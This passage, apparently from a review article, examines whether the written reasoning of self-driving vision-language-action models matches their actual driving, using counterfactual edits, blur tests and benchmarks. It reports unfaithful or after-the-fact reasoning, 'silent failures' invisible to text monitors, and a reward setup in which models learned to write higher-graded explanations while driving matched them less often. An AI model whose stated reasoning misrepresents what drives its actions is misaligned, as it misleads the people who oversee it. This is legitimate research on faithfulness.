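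Here v is the correction that the action expert predicts, and δ is the step size. With δ = 0.1, the expert makes ten corrections. Both the observations and the chain are inputs to v, so the expert can use the chain or bypass it, like the language models that Zaman and Srivastava describe. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that Alpamayo models still planned largely sensible paths when their chains were nonsense.

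### What the rewards improved

NVIDIA first trains the model to produce trajectories and then to imitate Chain of Causation examples. After imitation alone, the model may still mention causes that are not in the scene, or write one thing and do another. A final stage of reinforcement learning addresses both problems by favouring chains and paths that score above the average of several attempts at the same scene. The score has three parts:

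- **Reasoning:** a large reasoning model compares the chain with the reference label and grades it from 0 to 5 for naming the right behaviour and causes.
- **Consistency:** software translates the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the behaviour described in the chain. The model gets 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise.
- **Safety and path quality:** the model loses points for collisions, abrupt motion and distance from the human driver's path.

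*Alpamayo-R1* gives results for a small version with 0.5 billion parameters. Path error is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points on the planned path and the human driver's path.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
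| Plus reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

NVIDIA's headline gains of 45% in reasoning quality (from 3.1 to 4.5) and 37% in consistency with the action (from 0.62 to 0.85) come from the version without the safety reward. With all three rewards, the gains are about 42% and 34%. Increases were expected because the training rewarded both qualities, and neither figure measures faithfulness. For example, a model that brakes because of the dashboard's brake indicator, but writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, would still get the top consistency score.

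When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning (second row of the table), the grade rose just as much, but consistency fell to 0.53 and the path error grew slightly. The model had learned to write explanations that earned higher grades, but its driving matched them less often.

Learning to write chains of reasoning seemed to improve planning. On difficult recordings, the best of six planned paths was on average 0.868 m from the human driver's path, compared with 0.994 m for a model trained on paths alone. A model trained to name only its basic actions, without reasons, reached 0.928 m, so about half of the gain may come from naming the manoeuvre. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but this difference means little because the margins of error were two to three points.

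NVIDIA's released models are larger than the one in the table. *VLADriveBench* (2026) says Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture as R1 but adds reinforcement learning to align the chain with the action, which suggests that the released R1 did not have this training.

### Showing the labeller what happened next

Developers who use a model to write chains of thought for driving commonly show it the path the car actually took, which makes it easier to get a chain that fits that path. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the text. They picked 100 scenes in which the driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply, and had Qwen3.5-397B, a large vision-language model, write two chains for each. Both prompts had the same images and instructions, but one also included ten points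 along the car's future path. Neither prompt asked the model to justify a known action.

Two annotators independently graded all 200 chains without knowing which prompt had produced them. They counted a severe hallucination when the model had invented something important, such as an object, an event or a traffic sign. The rate was 50.0% for chains written with the future path in view and 29.0% for those written without it. In one case, the model explained a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. The annotators then compared the two chains for each scene. They preferred the chain written without the path in 60.5% of 200 judgements and the one written with it in 24.0%. The rest were ties.

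Huang and colleagues call this trajectory anchoring bias. The experiment resembles a hint test in which the recorded path is the hint, and it is good evidence that the path changes what the model writes. The paper calls its main score "causal faithfulness", but the annotators graded quality, such as grounding and coherence. The scenes were hard by design, so the rates may be lower in ordinary driving. Even with the path hidden, the severe hallucination rate was 29%, which is high for training data. The study did not test NVIDIA's procedure, but GPT-5 is also given the future path there, so the same bias could affect its labels.

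Rationalisations can still be useful for training. In *ReasonDrive*, Chahe and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o the correct answers to DriveLM questions and asked it to write reasoning that led to them. They then trained four models on these chains and, separately, on the answers alone. Training on the chains gave a higher overall score for Llama 3.2 (0.55 against 0.34 for answers alone), the larger Qwen model (0.54 against 0.33) and the smaller one (0.45 against 0.37), but a lower score for Llava (0.51 against 0.54). Part of the improvement may be due to format. When trained on answers alone, the three models that benefited from the chains produced text with almost no word overlap with the reference answers, so they may never have learned the expected form.

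### Deciding before seeing the options

Developers can use the recorded path to check a model's decision even if the model can't see that path while it reasons. Huang and colleagues do this with AD-MCQ, a benchmark that turns planning into a multiple-choice question. They grouped 489,042 recorded paths into 8,192 typical ones. The correct option for a scene is the typical path closest to what the driver did, and the wrong options are similar paths that differ, for example, in when the car brakes.

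A model that sees the options at the start may simply compare them and then write reasons for the one it picks. To avoid this, the model is first shown only the scene. It explains what the scene implies and commits to a decision, such as slowing down and then going straight. It then sees the options and has to pick the one that best matches this decision.

The full method, DEFT-RLVR, adds reinforcement learning with this reward:

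reward = (1 if the chosen path is correct, otherwise 0) × (weighted share of criteria met)

Another model writes the criteria for each scene in advance, without access to the recorded path, and a model judge checks the first-stage reasoning against them. For example, if three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the reasoning meets the first and last, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67, provided the chosen path is correct. If the path is wrong, the score is zero regardless of the reasoning.

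These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL on 500 difficult scenes:

| When the model sees the options | Training reward | Correct path | Reasoning score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the scene | None | 28.1% | – |
| After deciding | None | 56.6% | 0.431 |
| With the scene | Correct choice | 61.1% | 0.428 |
| After deciding | Correct choice | 76.4% | 0.442 |
| After deciding | Correct choice × criteria | 77.9% | 0.658 |

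Delaying the options doubled accuracy without any training. Rewarding correct choices then added almost 20 points of accuracy but hardly changed the reasoning score. The criteria raised the reasoning score by half but accuracy by only 1.5 points, so in this experiment gains in accuracy were largely separate from gains in reasoning. On nuScenes scenes, which were not part of the training, the full method raised accuracy from 39.6% to 49.5%.

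Training the same model to imitate Qwen3.5-397B worked even better on the driving scenes, with 84.1% accuracy and a reasoning score of 0.934. But it lowered the model's average on general vision tests from 54.8% to 51.8%, while DEFT-RLVR raised that average to 56.1%. The reasoning score may also be inflated, because Qwen3.5-397B both wrote the examples that the model imitated and graded the results.

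A choice counts as correct here if it matches one human driver's, although another path might have been just as safe. Choosing a path from a list is also not the same as driving. Making the model decide before it sees the options prevents them from shaping its reasoning, but does not rule out other hidden causes, such as a tendency to continue at the current speed.

### Reasoning without words

Some developers doubt that a driving model should reason in text. In *LaST-VLA*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) cite work on two driving models, AdaThinkDrive and AutoVLA, in which written reasoning made planning worse in some situations. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that AutoVLA learns to reason at length only when necessary. In separate experiments, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that written reasoning had no discernible benefit for planning.

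One possible reason is that words are imprecise about space. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that a plausible chain can be unsafe if it puts a pedestrian in the wrong place. Another problem is that writing the text takes time. In NVIDIA's tests, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a path, and it spent 70 of those writing about 40 pieces of text. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers roughly a metre in 70 milliseconds. For the released 10-billion-parameter model, *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes 78.5% of the running time to generating text piece by piece.

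The alternative to written reasoning is latent reasoning. Normally a language model converts its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a piece of text at each step. In latent reasoning it feeds the numbers directly into the next step, so nobody can read the reasoning as they could read a sentence. *DriveFoundry* (2026) cites six driving models that work this way.

LaST-VLA uses 48 of these lists, 12 for the geometry of the scene and 36 for how it will change. Luo and colleagues train the lists to match the internal features of two other models, one that reconstructs 3D scenes and one that predicts video. Early in training, they block the planning stage from using the images directly, so it has to get all its information about the scene through the lists. Later they restore direct access, so the planned path can again depend on the images without using the lists.

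The NAVSIM benchmark scores planned paths out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. On it, the model scored 86.0 without reasoning, 87.2 with written reasoning, 89.8 with latent reasoning and 91.3 when the latent steps also had to match the two other models. Written reasoning raised the overall score only because the car made more progress (83.0 instead of 79.6). Its scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap all fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points, which may be noise. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) also reports that its latent method was faster and produced better driving than either written reasoning or no reasoning.

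When a model uses latent reasoning, engineers can no longer read its reasoning to discover that it mistook a signpost for a pedestrian. Researchers can still change the numbers it reasons with and see whether the path changes, but they need other tools to work out what those numbers represent. If passengers or investigators want an explanation in words, the developer has to generate it separately, and it may be the kind of rationalisation that Kim and colleagues tried to avoid in 2018.

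## Do driving explanations match the scene and the manoeuvre?

Anyone with the camera images and the planned path can check a driving model's text against both. The images show whether the text is true and whether it leaves out something important, and the path shows whether the car will do what the text describes. Some benchmarks compare the text only with another text.

### Agreement with a reference answer

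On DriveLMM-o1, the set of driving questions built by Ishaq and colleagues, a model judge compares each chain with a reference that people have corrected. It gives 12 marks from 1 to 10, and each chain's reasoning score is

reasoning score = 10 × (sum of the 12 marks) / 12

Five of the marks are specific to driving, and they include whether the chain puts the most serious risks first and whether it respects traffic rules. The others come from a general benchmark for visual reasoning. One of these, "Faithfulness-Step", measures "how well the model's reasoning steps align with the ground truth" (wording reproduced in *OmniDrive-R1*, 2026). It measures the explanation's quality rather than its faithfulness, because the ground truth contains no information about how the model reached its answer.

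*Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (Chen, Jia and Zhong, 2026) publishes a judge prompt that includes only the question, the reference and the model's response, so the judge doesn't see the road either. Even the hallucination mark therefore depends on the reference, and a model may lose points for mentioning a cyclist the annotators missed.

The marks also overlap. Four measure some form of completeness, and two of those have nearly the same description. Yet the model that Chen and colleagues trained scored 85.5 out of 100 on one ("Informativeness-Step") and 61.3 on the other ("Semantic Coverage-Step"). Its highest mark, 96.7, was for avoiding repetition, which has little to do with driving.

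Models with higher reasoning scores don't always answer more questions correctly. In the same paper, Qwen3-VL-8B has a reasoning score of 77.8 but answers only 55.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 65.7 and answers 61.3% correctly. The model trained by Chen and colleagues came first on both measures (80.0 and 79.1%), although its lead in reasoning was within the margin of error. They trained it on chains that a larger model wrote with access to the correct answer, and they describe these chains as explanations of a known answer. The rubric cannot distinguish such explanations from reasoning that led to the answer.

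### Knowing which objects matter

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell what influences the car from what is merely visible. Suppose a car drives through a green light, past a pedestrian standing by the crosswalk and another car parked on the shoulder. The light is active, because the car would not have gone ahead without it. The pedestrian is dormant, meaning that one step into the road would change what the car should do. The parked car is a distractor, meaning that it is visible but has no influence on the car.

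The benchmark has 7,285 questions about recorded drives from nuScenes, most of them yes-or-no. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the causal labels and people reviewed them all, correcting labels in 46% of the scenes. Most corrections changed a supposed cause to a distractor. When two annotators labelled 50 scenes independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.81 overall but 0.63 for telling dormant objects from the rest. An object counts as active if the car would have behaved differently without it. The labels are based on judgement because nobody can rerun a recorded drive with the object removed.

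Two model judges also graded the written reasoning from 0 (missing) to 2 (present) on four points: where things are, how they affect the car, what the effect depends on, and whether the reasoning fits the answer. These are the results for five of the 13 models:

| Model | Correct answers | Spatial content | Mechanism | Conditionality | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.56% | 1.15 | 1.25 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 1.19 |
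| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.04% | 1.41 | 1.45 | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.35 |
| Orion (driving) | 57.25% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| RecogDrive (driving) | 54.25% | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | 36.86% | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Orion and RecogDrive are three points apart in accuracy, but RecogDrive's reasoning score is more than six times as high. Orion's accuracy is also understated. It got none of the multiple-choice questions right, and Chembu and colleagues attribute this to software that could not read its answers. On yes-or-no questions alone, it reached 68.7%. A reasoning score of zero means that the content is missing, so Orion probably wrote very little reasoning rather than bad reasoning.

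Among the 13 models that Chembu and colleagues compared, those with better answers tend to write better reasoning. The correlation between accuracy and reasoning score, calculated from their published figures, is about 0.56, or 0.79 without Orion. Their conclusion that a model's rank on the questions does not predict its rank on reasoning is therefore too strong, but the exceptions are large enough that neither score can replace the other.

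All 13 models scored lowest on conditionality. For example, a chain of thought might be right that the pedestrian by the crosswalk doesn't affect the manoeuvre, but omit that this holds only while the pedestrian stays on the kerb.

Four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, answered fewer questions correctly than the 45.8% expected from guessing. OmniDrive scored lowest, at 24.1%. Poor understanding alone would not explain a score so far below chance. Answers that the software could not read counted as wrong, and a model biased towards answering yes would fail many of the questions about distractors, so some of these scores may reflect format more than understanding.

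The benchmark also tests whether the planned path changes when the prompt describes a change to the scene, such as a light turning red. In most models it changed too little or too much. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, adjusting its path in the right direction in 48.7% of cases. These results are limited evidence about driving, because a model trained to plan from what its cameras show could ignore a red light described only in the prompt and still stop at a real one.

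### Giving a model reasons to overtake

The questions in CausalDriveBench are about why the recorded car behaved as it did, not why the model being tested made its own decision. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) study the model's decision more directly by changing the reasons it receives. In their scenario, an automated car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road where a double solid line forbids overtaking. The opposite lane is empty, and most experts in an earlier study recommended overtaking anyway. Three GPT-4.1 models of different sizes received a simulator image and a description of the situation, then chose between overtaking and staying behind.

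All three models stayed behind in all 30 runs when the prompt gave only a basic description of the task. The researchers then added 13 considerations from interviews with experts, including safety, traffic rules, efficiency, comfort and fairness. They instructed the models to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against each other. With this prompt, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it also had to reason step by step. The smallest model overtook in none of the runs with the added considerations alone, and in eight when it also had to reason step by step.

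The added text clearly affected the decision, but the researchers always added all 13 considerations together, so the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered. The prompt also allowed the model to weigh the law against other aims, which may explain much of the change.

In a second experiment the researchers kept the considerations, put an oncoming car in the scene and varied the circumstances. Their statistical model starts from a 12.4% chance of overtaking, with the oncoming car 1.7 seconds from a collision, and estimates the effect of changing one circumstance at a time:

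| Change | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% (no significant effect) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

In the last row, limiting the explanation's length nearly eliminated overtaking, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the explanation merely reports the decision. With no other traffic, the same limit increased overtaking. The largest model overtook in 29 of 30 runs with the limit, but in only 15 or 23 without it, depending on the style of reasoning requested.

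Suryana and colleagues take the effects of context as evidence that the stated reasons shape decisions and are not post-hoc rationalisations. But they checked only whether the explanations acknowledged that overtaking was illegal, and all 360 did. Their results would allow a stricter check. If an explanation justifies overtaking by the long wait behind the cyclist, it cites something that had no measurable effect on the decision. If it cites the passenger's hurry, it gets the direction of the effect wrong, because mentioning the hurry made overtaking less likely.

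### Comparing Alpamayo-R1's words with the road

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran the 10-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo-R1 on 100 recorded clips, three times each with different random seeds. Software searched the 300 chains of thought for keywords in ten categories of object and ten of action, then compared the objects mentioned with automatic labels of the scene and the actions mentioned with the planned path.

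Entity fidelity measures the overlap between the text and the scene:

entity fidelity = (number of things mentioned that are present) / (number of things that are mentioned, relevant, or both)

Whether something is relevant depends on its position. For example, a pedestrian is relevant if they are less than 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and less than 15 metres to either side.

Action fidelity is 1 if the path carries out the stated action and 0 if it doesn't. A stop requires a final speed below 0.5 metres per second. Slowing down requires a drop in speed of more than 1.0 (the paper gives this threshold in units of acceleration). A turn requires at least a metre of sideways movement in the stated direction.

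Suppose the chain reads "stop because the vehicle ahead is braking". The labels show the vehicle ahead, a car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement. The chain mentions one of these three relevant things, so entity fidelity is 1/3. The planned path slows from 8 to 3 metres per second without stopping, so action fidelity is 0. Overall fidelity, which appears to be the average of the two, is about 17%. If the chain had read "slow down" instead of "stop", action fidelity would have been 1 and overall fidelity about 67%.

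Mayumu and colleagues report these results, with the fidelity scores based on the 282 runs that had labelled obstacles:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entity fidelity | 35.3% |
| Action fidelity | 49.6% |
| Overall fidelity | 42.5% |
| Mentions of things that were not there | 25 (8.9%) |
| Pedestrians present but not mentioned | 94 (33.3%) |
| Claimed stops not carried out | 37.9% |
| Claimed slowing not carried out | 31.0% |
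| Clips where the text changed with the random seed | 88 of 100 |

They conclude that the reasoning matches reality less than half the time, but the 42.5% is an average of partial scores, not the share of chains that were right. Most of what the chains mentioned was present in the scene. The labels confirmed 98.1% of the lead vehicles and 75.4% of the crossing traffic they mentioned. The low entity score therefore comes mainly from omissions, many of which may be by design, because Alpamayo's training labels are meant to name only the causes of a decision. In the example above, the vehicle ahead may well be the only cause, in which case a perfect chain by that standard would still score 1/3.

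The figure for pedestrians has the same weakness. Someone walking on the pavement 25 metres behind the car would count as missed. The paper calls the 94 cases scenes, but 94 is a third of the 282 runs, which came from only 100 clips, so the same pedestrian can count up to three times. Some of these omissions may be dangerous, but the total doesn't show how many. It also doesn't show whether the model detected the pedestrian, because the keyword search only looks for a mention of one.

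Keyword matching may miss a pedestrian described as "a woman with a pushchair" and wrongly accept "no pedestrians ahead" as a mention of pedestrians. The automatic labels also could not confirm a red light or a construction barrier, because the object types that the paper lists are automobiles, people, trailers and trams.

### Stops that the path does not complete

The comparison with the path is more worrying, because a passenger who reads "stop" will expect the car to stop. But 37.9% probably overstates the rate of contradiction, because Alpamayo's path covers only 6.4 seconds. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, slowing by 1.5 metres per second every second, needs more than nine seconds to stop. It would still be moving at about 4 metres per second at the end of the planned path, and the test would count this as a failure to stop. Mayumu and colleagues describe the failed stops as cases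 where the model "continues instead", but do not separate cars that were still braking from cars that never slowed. They also don't report the number of stops stated in the chains.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports low consistency between text and path in 53.3% of runs, which would be 160 of the 300, but counts only 78 mismatches. Perhaps the software found no action it could check in the chains from many of the other runs.

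The mismatches were mostly about speed, since claims about staying in the lane or moving over slightly always matched the path. Mayumu and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that plans the path has no explicit way to commit to a speed, but this seems unlikely because that part produces a sequence of accelerations. Another possible cause is that the released R1 apparently lacked the training that rewards agreement between text and path.

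### Blurring the camera images

Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera's images and covered 10% of them, then checked whether the text and the path changed. Both changed in 221 of 265 valid runs (83.4%), which they classify as faithful. In 38 runs (14.3%), the path changed but the text didn't. They call these silent failures, because someone who monitors only the text would miss them. Only the text changed in five runs, and neither changed in one.

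These figures need a control, because the text often changes without any blur. In 88 of the 100 clips, the three runs on the original images did not all produce the same chain. In each of those clips, at least two of the three possible pairs of runs must differ, so the overall rate at which two runs on the same clip produced different text was somewhere between 59% and 88%. With the blur, the text changed in 226 of 265 runs, or 85%. The blur may therefore have raised the rate by as much as about 26 percentage points, or not at all. Rerunning the original images with a new seed and making the same comparison would have shown how much.

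The path also varies by chance. Mayumu and colleagues planned two paths for each blurred input, and these typically differed by about a metre, so some of the silent failures may be ordinary variation between paths. If the path moves by half a metre while the text still reads "follow the vehicle ahead", that may not be a failure at all, since the text can be true of both paths.

Even with a proper control, a change in both the text and the path would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because the blur can affect each independently. The classification also doesn't check whether the new text fits the new path. If blurring changes the planned manoeuvre in the text from a stop to a left turn, but the car drives straight on both times at different speeds, the run counts as faithful.

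### A criterion that unused text would meet

Mayumu and colleagues also define perfect faithfulness in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They require

I(text; path | scene) ≈ 0

Someone who already knows the scene should learn nothing more about the path from reading the text. The idea is that the text and the path should both follow from the scene, and that the text should not rationalise the path.

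Suppose a model is run many times on the same junction. In half of the runs it writes "yield" and brakes, and in the other half it writes "proceed" and drives on. The scene alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about the path, and reading the text removes it. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, and the model fails the criterion even if its text determines the path. Now suppose the model still writes each word half the time, but brakes or drives on regardless of what it wrote. The text then gives no information about the path, so the mutual information is zero and the model passes.

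A high value would not prove faithfulness either, because the model could choose a path first and then write text to match. The criterion would make more sense for a model that always produces the same text and path for a given scene, but the value would then be zero whatever the text contains. The paper does not estimate this value for Alpamayo-R1, but it reports that path error was 34.5% higher in runs with low fidelity scores (2.28 metres against 1.69). A low score could therefore be a useful warning sign, but the link may arise because crowded scenes are harder both to describe completely and to drive through.

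## Does the planned path depend on the written reasoning?

A driving model's text and path can agree because both follow from the same camera images, so researchers test for dependence by changing or withholding the text while the road stays the same. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set a strict standard for such tests. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the images must not keep the car in its lane independently of the text. The researchers therefore consider agreement between text and path necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

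Three studies ran tests of this kind. Their conclusions range from no dependence to strong dependence, even though two of the studies tested some of the same models.

### Driving without images or reasoning

*More Than Meets the Eye?* compared how well similar models drove when trained with and without reasoning. Its dataset, DriveMind, was built from nuPlan, a public collection of real drives. Each of the roughly 50,000 examples contains camera images, a chain of thought, the path the human driver took, and a text description of the car's current motion, recent positions and route (the "textual priors"). The study trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on versions of these examples with some parts left out.

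They tested the models in closed loop, which means that the simulated car follows the plan and the model then plans again from wherever the car has ended up. The score runs to 100 and covers matters such as collisions and progress. These are the results for planning three seconds ahead:

| Input to the model | Writes reasoning | Closed-loop score | Path error (ADE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and all textual priors | Yes | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
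| Images and all textual priors | No | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| All textual priors, no images | No | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Images, current motion and route | Yes | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| Images and route | Yes | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| Images only | Yes | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

Reasoning did not improve planning. The model without images planned just as well, although it could not detect a red light or a pedestrian. Removing the textual priors hurt planning far more. The researchers therefore hypothesize that current training produces reasoning as a by-product, while planning relies mostly on the textual priors. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

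They also edited the chains of the model in the first row. When they replaced the driving decision in each chain with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was still 92.17. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene left it at 92.27.

Small errors in the textual priors had much larger effects. In one test, the researchers added a false sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed. If the plan followed this false figure exactly, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would drift 3 metres in three seconds. Across 300 scenes, the end of the path moved on average 2.17 times as far as this calculation predicts. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent positions from left to right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction, but in every case they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

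### What DriveMind leaves open

A moving car can't change its motion much in three seconds, so its speed and recent positions predict most of the path. The models therefore needed little reasoning to do well on the test. The researchers take the high score of the model without images as a sign that the benchmark is weak. The main comparison also lacks a model trained with neither the textual priors nor the reasoning, which would show whether reasoning helps when the priors are removed.

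Another problem is that GPT-4.1 wrote the training chains after being shown the human driver's future path, and was told to sound as if it were predicting that path. Huang and colleagues found that showing a model the future path makes its explanations worse. Human reviewers of DriveMind sent back only 2 of about 5,000 chains, but one of their criteria was consistency with the driver's path, which a chain written from that path would easily meet. Training on these rationalisations may have taught the models to rationalise.

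Yet the same procedure should have encouraged the models to use the text. During training, the model predicts the path with the example chain as one of its inputs, and that chain contained hints about the future that the other inputs lacked. Perhaps the hints were too coarse to matter, since "slow down" adds little when the motion data already predict the path to within a third of a metre.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, and the score fell slightly to 91.74. They describe this as a stress test of their hypothesis, but the rewards were for accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right format, and none favoured a path that followed the text.

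Their analysis of attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, is also less clear than they suggest. While the model wrote the path, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to the textual priors, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. The reasoning's share is substantial, and attention doesn't show what effect the text had.

### Replacing the text in simulation

For *VLADriveBench*, researchers at Uber replaced the text of three finished models as the models drove. Before it plans, ORION answers questions about what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. The other two, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, each write a single sentence.

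The researchers call the replacement a splice. With Alpamayo it works as follows:

1. The model receives the camera images and motion data as usual.
2. Software removes the sentence the model wrote and inserts another of similar length and style.
3. The language model processes the new sentence piece by piece, as if it had written it, and this rebuilds the internal state that the action expert reads.
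4. The action expert plans a path from that state, with the images and the random seed unchanged.

With ORION, the researchers replaced all three answers before the planning step. To check whether the procedure itself changed the path, they also put each model's own text through it. Alpamayo's individual plans did not change, and ORION's moved by less than 2 millimetres.

Before editing anything, the researchers checked whether the text and the path agreed about speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. ORION had the highest agreement, at 74–100% depending on the situation and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell from 96% to 13% as it approached a stopped car in its lane. The researchers explain that Alpamayo brakes early and is soon crawling, while its text still prescribes braking.

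The action measure may also have put Alpamayo at a disadvantage. Above walking pace, it counts a change only if the target speed differs from the current speed by more than 10%, which is 0.3 metres per second at a speed of 3 metres per second. If the target is for the next control step, a tenth of a second later, only acceleration or braking harder than 3 metres per second squared would count, which is firm braking for an ordinary car. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, the measure classified all but one of 4,542 readings from the two Alpamayo models as holding speed.

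### A repeated word slows ORION down

ORION's agreement with its own text turned out to say little about cause. The researchers chose a text that ORION had written at a moment when it braked and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty city road. They then tried the same words in random order, strings of a single word, and new texts about hazards:

| Inserted text | Average change in planned distance after 3 s |
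|---|---|
| ORION's own text from a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 m |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "depicts", 3 times per answer | +0.23 m |
| "depicts", 150 times per answer | −3.72 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |

The effect persisted after shuffling made the text meaningless, and a meaningless string nearly doubled the effect. The original text had recommended keeping speed. When the text called for a stop, ORION planned to go further. In closed-loop driving with the pedestrian text, ORION's average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second.

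ORION's written reasoning changes the planned path, but the meaning of the text has no recognisable effect. So it isn't quite accurate to call the reasoning epiphenomenal (accompanying the action without causing it), as the researchers do. The hazard texts also had almost the same description of a clear day and a dry road, and ORION seems to respond more to the scene description than to the objects or the decision. This may be why a pedestrian and a red light had nearly the same effect.

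ORION was trained on examples from CARLA, the simulator used for these tests, so unfamiliar images can't explain the result. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, its text mentioned things that weren't there in 50–72% of cases, depending on the distance, compared with 17–21% for the Alpamayo models.

### Alpamayo 1.5 brakes for a car that isn't there

On the same empty road, the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel changed with the content of the text. A sentence about stopping for a stationary car shortened the planned distance after two seconds by 0.39 metres on average. One about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres.

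These are effects on single plans. In closed loop, the researchers inserted the sentence at every step, and the effect of the sentence about a car accumulated. Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 2.1 metres less than usual after 2 seconds, 10.2 metres less after 4 seconds, and 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds. Steady extra braking of about 1.2 metres per second squared would produce almost the same figures, so the model kept braking gently rather than making an emergency stop. The sentence about accelerating made no measurable difference to the distance.

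Replacing the written reasoning did make a difference on a suburban route where Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck. With its own text, which mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist, the model failed to finish in all four attempts. It finished every time when that text was replaced with a sentence about a clear road.

Alpamayo-R1's planned distance changed in the same directions but by less. It fell by 0.07 metres with the sentence about a car, roughly a sixth of the newer model's change, and by 0.04 metres with the sentence about a pedestrian, roughly an eighth.

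### When the text contradicts a real obstacle

The researchers then put an obstacle on the road and inserted the sentence about a clear road at every step. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped when it used its own text. With the false sentence, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane, the sentence had no effect.

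According to *VLADriveBench*, the text can override what the cameras show only if the obstacle is not too prominent. This is plausible, but there were few trials. The results for the two pedestrian positions differ by a single crash, and a car differs from a pedestrian in more than size. Both Alpamayo models also learned from real recordings, so the simulator's graphics were unfamiliar to them. The researchers expect that this made the images less influential, and the text more influential, than they would be on a real road. They therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits and are more confident in the direction of the effects.

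The crashes also show that faithfulness has a drawback, because a path that depends on the text will follow it even when the text is wrong. By the standard of Foutter and colleagues, a model is unfaithful if it stops for a real car after writing that the road is clear, even though it should stop.

### Comparing an edited sentence with blank cameras

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), from KAIST in South Korea, tested the same three models and a fourth, AutoVLA, on recorded drives instead of in a simulator. For the Alpamayo models, these were 349 events from NVIDIA's own dataset, so the images were of a familiar kind. The paper criticises the DriveMind study for never editing the text of a finished model. The swapped-decision test did edit such text, but only one part of the chain.

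A model might react to any change of wording, whatever it means. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had a language model paraphrase each chain, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

corrected effect = D(path with edited chain, path with original chain) − D(path with paraphrased chain, path with original chain)

D is the ADE between two paths. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and merely rewording it moves the path by 0.3, the corrected effect is 0.6 metres.

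They edited the text in five ways: they deleted it, replaced it with dots, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, and negated the decision with a fixed template. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. All figures in the table are average distances in metres.

| Model (recordings) | Deleted | Dots | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Blank cameras |
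|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (nuScenes) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
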